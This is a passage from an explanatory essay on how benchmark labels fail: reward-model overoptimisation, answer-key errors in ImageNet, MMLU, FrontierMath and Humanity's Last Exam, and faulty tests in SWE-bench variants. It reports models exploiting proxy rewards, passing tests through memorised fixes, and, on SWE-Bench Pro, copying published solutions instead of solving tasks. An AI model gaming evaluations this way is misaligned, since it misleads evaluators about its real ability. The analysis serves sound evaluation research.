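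Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall after the peak, because under that variant true quality rises along with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimised answers become unlike anything in the proxy's training data. In other experiments they had seen models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Heavy-tailed error could also cause a fall, and the penalty on distance would not prevent it. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point, by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous error in its favour. They tested two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and by searching for inputs with unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed,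 so they suspect that the decline in the 2022 experiments came from errors that depended on quality. They concede that a stronger search might have found heavier tails, and that OpenAI's reward models might differ from the open ones.

The 2022 experiments treat the gold model's scores as the target and measure how far the proxy's scores diverge from them. If the gold model itself rewarded something people don't want, optimisation could exploit that too without lowering the gold score. The experiments leave out this source of overoptimisation. That omission matters for benchmarks, and Gao and colleagues call it the main limitation of their work.

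Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also described the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but didn't eliminate the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

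### A walk along a fence

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy can first improve and then worsen performance on the true goal, even if the proxy contains no noise and its relationship to the goal never changes. The paper represents every possible way of behaving as a point in a region with many flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and moving further in that direction earns more reward. The proxy and the true reward point in somewhat different directions.

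In two dimensions, this is like a walker in a fenced field who wants to go north but has a faulty compass that points 60 degrees east of north. At first she gains 50 metres of northward distance for every 100 she walks. Then she reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees south of east. She turns right and follows it because every 100 metres she walks still takes her about 64 metres in the compass's direction, but it also takes her about 34 metres south. The compass error is the same as before, but the fence now blocks every way of following the compass that would also take her north.

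Early in training, a model can often raise its benchmark score by getting better at the task. Once it reaches the limit of what it can do, the only changes that still raise the score may be ones that fit the labels better but make the model worse at the task.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure can't be carried over to benchmarks because it depends on how they generated the environments and proxies. It does show that a decline is common but not inevitable. Declines were less likely when the proxy pointed in nearly the same direction as the true reward.

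They also derived a rule for when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the rule halts training as soon as further optimising the proxy might reduce the true reward. It prevented every decline in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. An evaluator would also need to know how inaccurate the proxy might be, which again requires some trusted measurement of the target.

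### How much more labelling helps

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of more labelled comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that optimisation could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

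That growth is very slow, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the square root of the logarithm by only about 41 per cent. The theory also implies that the amount of optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising less than this gives up some of the available gain, and optimising more risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. This is encouraging for cheap labels with random errors, although the experiment didn't include labels that consistently favour the wrong answer. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because the logarithm without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The gold standard was again a reward model, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

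### High scores without better explanations

Whereas optimisation exposed the errors in the reward model experiments, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reports a deliberate search for them. It examines benchmarks for methods that explain a text classifier's decision by highlighting words. If a classifier calls a film review positive, the explanation might highlight "great". The benchmarks are meant to measure faithfulness, which is whether the classifier relied on the highlighted words.

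Faithfulness has no ground-truth labels, so the ERASER benchmark uses two proxies. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. Sufficiency compares its confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text. In the version used by Hsia and colleagues, higher scores are better on both, and the two scores can't add up to more than 1.

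Both tests run the classifier on fragments that look nothing like ordinary reviews. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these fragments and wrapped it around the classifier. The wrapper outputs zero confidence in the original prediction when the detector detects that the highlighted words are missing, and complete confidence when it detects only those words. It passes full reviews to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same.

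With the wrapper, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one common method on film reviews. The sum of the two scores, averaged over four methods, rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on the reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on a set of yes-or-no questions. The sum reached its maximum of 1 in one case. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.77 on the reviews with the wrapper, while the best method without it scored 0.37.

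A second set of measures, EVAL-X, was meant to catch explanations that merely encode the classifier's answer. Hsia and colleagues defeated it by highlighting words typical of whichever verdict the classifier had reached. With ten highlighted words, accuracy on the EVAL-X test was 83.7 per cent, against 92.5 per cent for the classifier on full reviews. The gap was below the 10 per cent threshold they used as evidence of encoding.

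These attacks were deliberate, so they show that the exploits exist and take little effort, but not how often a researcher would find one by accident while honestly trying to improve a score.

### The case for optimising benchmarks

Hsia and colleagues argue that the whole purpose of a benchmark is to inspire people to raise a score within the rules, and that a good benchmark makes those efforts produce the improvements people want. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for years to reduce classification errors. They write that lowering the error rate required genuine advances in computer vision. ImageNet's labels were also proxies, but they probably offered few shortcuts for most of that period.

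In 2019, Recht and others tested whether years of competition had fitted models to the particular photographs in the test set. They collected new test images with a procedure that closely followed the original one. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking mostly stayed the same, and improvements on the old test set generally carried over to the new one. If those improvements had come mainly from choosing versions that happened to suit the old images, they should have largely disappeared.

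This is good evidence that reusing the same items did less harm than many people feared. It is much weaker evidence that the labels were valid, because the new labels came from a similar procedure and could share the old ones' faults. If the library benchmark's author wrote 100 new loans and forgot the Sundays again, a model that makes the same mistake would keep its lead.

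## How reliable are human-written answer keys?

Finding faults that old and new test sets share requires checking the labels against the items. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller did this in 2021 for ten widely used image, text and audio test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Finding the suspects

Two of the ten sets together contain about 60 million items, so the researchers couldn't check everything by hand. They used a method called confident learning to choose which items to check. A model estimates the probability of each class for every item, without having trained on that item. By comparing these probabilities with the recorded labels, the method estimates how often items of each true class carry each wrong label. A tiger, for instance, is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". The estimates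 add up to an expected number of errors. If that number is 500, the method flags the 500 items for which the probability of some other label most exceeds that of the recorded one.

Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample. They could choose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the recorded label as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose it.

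On average the workers confirmed only 51 per cent of the flags. The rate ranged from 15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90 per cent for the sound recordings in AudioSet. A model's disagreement with a label was therefore weak evidence of an error without a human check.

Confirmed errors averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the ten sets. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 photographs, or about 6 per cent.

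These figures are lower bounds because the workers never saw the unflagged items. Experts later reviewed about 1,900 ImageNet photographs, half of them unflagged, and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five. They found errors in 16 per cent of the unflagged photographs, which suggests that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20 per cent. But in more than half of these extra cases, the picture fitted both the recorded label and another one. Only about 3 per cent of the unflagged photographs had a wrong label with an obvious replacement.

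The way ImageNet was built explains many of the cases where two labels fit the same photograph. Its makers gathered photographs through image searches and asked crowd workers whether each one showed the object named in the search. A worker can truthfully confirm that a photograph shows a lamp even if a desk fills most of the picture.

### Why larger models matched more of the wrong labels

Northcutt and his colleagues also scored 34 ImageNet models before and after removing the errors, and the ranking hardly changed. But the ranking largely reversed when they scored the models only on the 1,428 photographs for which most workers had preferred the suggested label to the recorded one. NASNet-large ranked first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first.

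Some reversal was inevitable, since a prediction can match only one of the two labels, but that doesn't explain why the larger models tended to predict the wrong one. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the labelling mistakes follow patterns that also appear in the training labels, and that larger models learn these patterns more completely. Developers may also have chosen the designs of newer models using scores from test sets that included the wrong labels. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

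The way the photographs were selected probably exaggerates the reversal. A ResNet-50 had flagged them as possibly mislabelled and proposed the new labels, which gave models of similar design an advantage on these photographs. That advantage can't fully explain the reversal, because ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50 itself. The same trend also appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19.

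Once the researchers had dropped the photographs that the workers couldn't resolve, those with a clear replacement label made up only 2.9 per cent of the set, too few to affect the overall ranking. To imitate a noisier test set, the researchers removed correctly labelled photographs at random. When the mislabelled ones reached 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels. The larger models still scored higher on the original labels, so a developer with data this noisy would choose the worse model and see no sign of a problem.

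### Copying errors in MMLU

Question-answering benchmarks for language models have the same kinds of error. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, with questions that students collected from freely available online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. The experts looked for the original source of each question where they could. The checked questions make up a dataset called MMLU-Redux.

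More than 9 per cent of the sampled questions had an error. The sample gave small subjects the same weight as large ones, so the researchers adjusted the figure to an estimated 6.49 per cent for the full benchmark. The errors were concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong answer in the key. In one faulty item, the recommended way to prevent outbreaks of Ebola is to send the American army to West Africa.

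Many of these mistakes happened when a person or program copied the questions. In college chemistry, the last part of a question that ran over several lines sometimes became option A, and the original option D was dropped. Other questions may have lost their correct answer when somebody cut five options to four. A few errors have no known cause, such as a logic question whose key accepts one formula and rejects an equivalent one. Gema and colleagues complain that MMLU's makers documented their procedure poorly, which makes the errors hard to trace.

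Comparing questions with their sources would have caught the copying errors, but not questions that were already incomplete in the source. Some law questions depend on the jurisdiction without naming one, and an econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is not provided. Experts can also differ over whether such a question is faulty. In the five subjects where Gema and colleagues measured agreement on the type of error, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 and was 0.67 in virology, so the 57 per cent figure is approximate.

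### Real failures in saturated benchmarks

When the best models score around 95 per cent on a benchmark, developers often call it saturated, blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to a harder one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested that assumption on fifteen older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer disagreed with the answer key. If the key was wrong, they corrected it, and if the question was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, they removed it. They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks.

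Faulty questions accounted for most of the models' errors in eight of the fourteen benchmarks where the researchers could check. They caused 77 per cent of the errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 48 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which several developers had stopped reporting results. On the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, they caused 10 per cent.

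Some of the genuine failures had a pattern that a developer would have missed by dismissing the last 5 per cent as label noise. In one problem, a school with 67 classrooms of 66 pupils needs buses with six seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that this takes 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. When the researchers wrote similar problems whose answer was a prime number, the model made this mistake 20 per cent of the time. The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not fail in this way.

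The GSM8K figures also show that models don't always lose marks on faulty questions. The study's text gives the share of faulty questions as 5 per cent, but its detailed count lists 26 removed and one relabelled out of 300, or 9 per cent. On the original 300 questions, the models made an average of 10.1 errors, about half of which were genuine. A typical model therefore lost marks on only about five of the 27 faulty questions and gave the recorded answer to the others. The question writer's intention may often have been obvious despite the flaw. In one removed question, for example, ten stalls of cows become twenty halfway through. Contamination is another possible reason, since a model that has memorised the key can give the recorded answer even when the question makes no sense.

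Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that an audit that starts from disagreement between models and the key misses questions where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Such an audit therefore finds labels that reject correct answers more easily than labels that accept wrong ones, and its corrections will tend to raise scores. Gema and colleagues avoided this by having experts check randomly chosen questions, regardless of how the models had answered.

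Careful checkers make mistakes too. Both teams checked the same 100 high-school mathematics questions in MMLU and disagreed on one. According to Vendrow and colleagues, an expert on the other team had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Harder benchmarks need experts who are harder to find, and each question takes them longer to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, written by specialists and intended to be at the frontier of human knowledge. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse used one of its own agents and independent experts to compare 321 answers with published research, as Ríos (2025) describes in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. It concluded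 that 29 per cent of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature. About half were supported by the literature, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

The exam's makers responded with their own check and revised their paper. On a health-focused subset, their experts disagreed with 18 per cent of the answers. The makers said this would rise to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much disagreement should count as showing that an answer is wrong. Published papers can also be mistaken, so a contradiction in the literature doesn't prove that the key is wrong. Even so, 18 per cent is nearly three times the estimated error rate for MMLU. A model that answered every question as those experts would could score only about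 82 per cent on that subset.

The way the exam was built helps explain the errors. The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. The makers also accepted only questions that leading models failed, so an easy question with a wrong key could get in because the models' correct answers were marked wrong.

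Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and a filter removes every question that models answer correctly according to the key. If the models can answer 80 per cent of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes 760 of them and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent, and it would reach about 34 per cent if the models could answer 90 per cent of the sound questions. This is regressional Goodhart in the construction of the benchmark itself, since its makers select for difficulty and get errors as well. The remedy is to focus review on the questions that survive the filter.

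FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of the chemistry and biology questions after its audit.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows that a benchmark's estimated error rate can be far from the real one. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its original problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, estimated at its release that 7 per cent of the problems had errors. In October 2025, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious.

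In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set, and the corrected version appeared on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

Epoch calls the errors small but critical, and the benchmark's design makes such errors hard to see. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so that a model can't guess them. But a slip in the author's derivation produces a different large integer that looks just as plausible as the right one. A reviewer can be sure of the answer only by solving the problem again, which may take days. Reading the author's solution is quicker but makes it easy to repeat the author's mistake.

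The errors also affected what people concluded about the models. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI counted every problem in the three easier tiers that any model had ever solved, and got 165 out of 290. It guessed that repeated attempts would raise the share to at most 70 per cent. After allowing 10 per cent for errors, it concluded that about 20 per cent of the problems were probably out of reach. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none. The same result would be expected whether the problems were too hard or their answer keys were wrong. The later audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so the 10 per cent allowance was far too small. Models may already have solved some of the problems that Epoch AI considered out of reach.

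According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all the models scored higher on the corrected set, and their ranking stayed similar. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the corrections. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35 per cent to 72.5 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest tier, and attributes most of this to the corrected keys. Excluding the two public problems, that is about 17 of 48 problems before the corrections and 30 of 41 after. But Epoch corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so the corrections could explain nearly all of the gain only if GPT-5.5 solved all 12. It had solved at most 17 of the roughly 30 problems that needed no change, so some of the gain probably came from differences in how the two tests were run.

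### Do label errors matter if rankings survive?

A common defence of imperfect answer keys is that label errors do little harm because the better model still scores higher. FrontierMath and ImageNet both support this defence. It holds when the gaps between models are large and the errors affect all models alike, since such errors shrink every gap by the same factor. The uncorrected FrontierMath would have served almost as well for someone who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics.

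MMLU-Redux is weaker evidence than it seems that faulty questions change how models rank. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first in virology after the faulty questions were removed, but the earlier ranking covered dozens of models and the later one just ten. Only 43 virology questions remained, and the best and worst of the ten models, at 93 and 86 per cent, were three questions apart, which could easily be chance. The change in scores is much clearer, since the same ten models had scored between 55 and 60 per cent with the faulty questions included.

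The defence weakens as scores approach the ceiling, because the real gaps shrink while the number of wrong keys stays the same. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 60 of them with wrong keys. Models A and B are early ones, and C and D come later:

| Model | Right on the 940 sound questions | Matches the key on the 60 others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 660 | 5 | 66.5% |
| B | 560 | 16 | 57.6% |
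| C | 930 | 5 | 93.5% |
| D | 920 | 16 | 93.6% |

B and D each gain 11 marks on their rivals, A and C, by matching more of the key's wrong answers. The order of A and B doesn't change, because their scores on the correctly labelled questions differ by 100. C and D differ by only ten, so D, the worse model, comes out ahead. Therefore, if correcting the key didn't change the ranking when the benchmark was new, that is poor evidence that it wouldn't change the order of the top models years later.

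It is also hardest to assume that label errors affect all models equally when the models are strong. On ImageNet, the larger models matched more of the wrong labels. Gema and colleagues found that language models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in formal logic and professional law, and suggest that the models had memorised the faulty questions. That is plausible for the logic questions with wrong keys. It is less certain for law, where a question that fails to name a jurisdiction can still be keyed to the answer its author intended, and a model may reach that answer by guessing that the author meant the United States.

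A stable ranking also doesn't show how good the best model is, which is often what people want to know. Developers mistook real model failures on GSM8K for label errors and stopped looking at them, while Epoch mistook label errors in FrontierMath for the limits of the models. Neither mistake would have shown up in the order of the leaderboard.

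## How well do software tests stand in for correct work?

No answer key could list every correct way to repair a program, so coding benchmarks run the repaired program and check what it does. The label is a suite of tests, which can accept a solution that the test writer never thought of. As in the library example, the suite can also pass a bad program or fail a good one.

### How SWE-bench labels a fix

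SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts with an issue, a user's report of a bug or missing feature. The project's developers later resolved the issue with a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that also added or edited tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark turns this history into labels. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, or patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set comes from the original pull request and fails on the old code but passes on the repaired code. The second set passes before and after the original fix, so it catches patches that break something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test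 in both sets.

These labels take little extra work to produce because the developers had already written the tests, but they wrote them to confirm one particular fix. The tests cause false fails when they require a detail of that fix that the issue doesn't mention, and false passes when they leave part of the problem unchecked.

### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI, which uses such scores in deciding whether a model is safe to release, suspected that strict tests were making models look worse than they were. In one task, a user reported that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had agreed on while discussing the original fix, so a model that had never seen that discussion had almost no chance of passing.

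OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a severe problem. The reviews found that the tests might unfairly reject valid solutions in 61.1 per cent of the tasks, and that the issue was too vague in 38.3 per cent. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks and selected 500 of the remainder to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the removal of hard tasks does not fully explain the increase.

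The reviewers for SWE-bench Verified rated how clear each issue was and whether the tests rejected valid solutions. They had no rating for tests that accept wrong solutions and could report those only in a free-text comment. The benchmark was therefore better protected against false fails than against false passes.

### Faults among the remaining failures

Even the protection against false fails was incomplete. In a June 2025 report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the 500 tasks were still faulty. Of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, they checked 40 and judged 14 invalid.

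OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a higher figure from the company's own audit. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. That is 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. The 16 per cent is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

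The two estimates differ mainly because the reviewers judged similar tasks differently. Brand and Denain rejected 35 per cent of the tasks they checked. If OpenAI's engineers had rejected the same share of their 138 tasks, they would have rejected about 10 per cent of the benchmark.

Most of the faults OpenAI's audit found were of two kinds. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one task was to make a diagram generator in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import this function by name, although it does not appear in the issue description. A patch that produces correct diagrams with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

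In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task description had left out. For example, one task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library sympy that fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark gives the model only the issue about the function missing the root zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug described and then failed because they hadn't fixed the other two.

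### How memory helps a model pass

Such tests are much easier to pass for a model that has memorised the original fix. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI developers often train models on the projects' code and release notes. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

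OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material. Because GPT-5 was trying to draw out whatever they remembered, the results don't show how much that exposure raised their scores.

Memorisation can still change a ranking. Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks have unfair tests and the rest are sound. One model solves 400 of the sound tasks and none of the unfair ones, scoring 80 per cent. A second model solves only 380 of the sound tasks but has memorised enough to pass 31 of the unfair ones. It scores 82.2 per cent, although it is worse at the work the benchmark is supposed to measure.

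Without memorised answers or lucky guesses, a model can score at most 83.6 per cent in this example. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9 per cent. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

The data-labelling company Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid both vague issues and contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. People rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements, and checked that the tests were relevant. The tasks were also larger, and their original fixes averaged 107 lines of code across four files. The best score rose from 23.3 per cent, set by GPT-5,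 to 80.3 per cent eight months later.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two separate ways. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation of five months earlier. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

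Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

### How much of the 80.3 per cent came from broken tasks?

If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound. A model that scores 80.3 per cent must have earned at least 7.7 points on broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. With the engineers' figure of 34.1 per cent, the minimum is 14.4 points. If the model solved only nine in ten of the sound tasks, it would have earned 15 points on broken tasks using the 27.4 per cent figure, or 21 using the engineers' figure.

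Some passes on broken tasks have an innocent explanation. When a task's tests are too lenient, a complete and correct patch still passes them. The agent review found that lenient tests were the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4 per cent. But even if the model passed all of those tasks, another 3.6 to 5 points must have come from tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model can sometimes pass these legitimately too, by following the naming conventions of the surrounding code.

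A model may pass the tests because it already had the answer. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution instead of working it out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a repaired version of the benchmark, reports that one leading model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked its access to those solutions, the model still solved 237 of the 351 tasks, or about two thirds. The other 114 had added as much as 15.6 points to its score.

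Some of those 114 may have been ordinary variation between runs. But when another repair project that Dan and colleagues describe blocked access to the solutions, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. If chance were the main cause, the two numbers would have been much closer.

### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's February audit started with tasks that a model had often failed, and the filter in its July audit relied partly on records of failures. Both audits were therefore more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work. The audits of answer keys that started from models' disagreements with the key had the same bias.

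An independent audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February, avoided this bias by covering 100 tasks chosen at random. The most common problem it found was that the tests were too lenient. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of the relevant tests supplied an email address, so a patch that still required one would have passed. The auditor suspected that Scale AI had collected any code change that touched a test file, even if the developers had only adjusted old tests to fit the new code. In another task, the tests enforced a bug by requiring the program to report that 3 was *not* missing from a list that didn't contain it, so a correct patch would fail. One person did this audit with the help of a language model, so the exact counts should be treated with caution.

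SWE-bench Verified also has lenient tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites SWE-ABS, a project that generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote new tests to reject them. The new tests rejected about 20 per cent of the previously accepted patches from 30 leading systems, and all 30 systems changed rank. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because new tests can be too strict. Brand and Denain warn that if only the original fix can pass a new test, the task becomes harder or even impossible.

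### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu studied the opposite problem, tests that are too strict. They had two language models read the instructions and tests for every task in SWE-bench Verified, and flagged a task only if both models judged its tests too strict. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. The 30 leading systems solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged tasks, compared with 88 per cent of the rest.

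The flagged tasks might have been harder, so their low success rate doesn't prove that the tests were unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the tests, removing only requirements that the instructions didn't settle, and regraded 2,186 failed patches. Sixty-one per cent passed. As a comparison, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither of the two reviewing models had flagged, and 29 per cent of the failed patches on those tasks passed. They inspected some of these passing patches and found that most had fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Looser tests therefore let some bad patches through, so 61 per cent is an upper limit on the share that had been correct all along.

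Counting every newly accepted patch as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each system's total, with a median of 45. As a rough calculation of how this offsets the false passes, suppose a system passes 375 of the 500 tasks, or 75 per cent. If a fifth of its accepted patches are wrong, it loses 75 tasks, and if 45 of its rejected patches are right, it gains 45. Its true total would be 345, or 69 per cent. The official score is only 6 points too high, even though 120 of the 500 verdicts are wrong, because the two kinds of error largely cancel out, as they did with the judge of the library letters. Both error figures are uncertain and may be too high, but the calculation shows how a total can be believable even when many of the labels behind it are wrong.

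### Repairing the instructions instead

Researchers can make a task fair either by loosening a test or by telling the model what the test will check. Dan and colleagues mostly did the latter for SWE-Bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that AI agents had flagged. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new text alone. The team kept the rewritten task only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for false fails, and few benchmarks have used anything like it.

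The researchers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66 per cent in total. That is twice OpenAI's figure, but 223 of the repairs only changed how the grading software ran the tests or read their results. The main fault was a requirement missing from the instructions in 141 tasks and lenient tests in 34. The engineers didn't write new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with lenient tests.

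| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks examined | Tasks found faulty | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | Verified | 40 that five systems failed | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | All 500, for strict tests only | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agents | Pro | 286 flagged | 200 | 27% |
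| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | Pro | 286 flagged | 249 | 34% |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro | All 731 | 480 repaired or removed | 66% |

Claude Opus 5 passed the tests for 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. This is good evidence that the tests now reject very few correct patches, since more such rejections would have lowered the score. The score doesn't show whether the tests accept wrong patches, because those would also raise it. The researchers confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but a test that rejects an empty patch can still accept a half-finished one.

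OpenAI's preferred remedy is for experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch. This avoids the mismatch between an old issue and an old test suite, but it doesn't guarantee clear instructions. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, the benchmark that Artificial Analysis adopted in place of SWE-Bench Pro. In 29 of its 113 tasks, the instructions omitted at least one requirement that most of the successful models had ignored. It is unclear whether a patch that ignores such a requirement is wrong, and therefore whether the patch should have passed the tests.

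### Would the project accept the patch?

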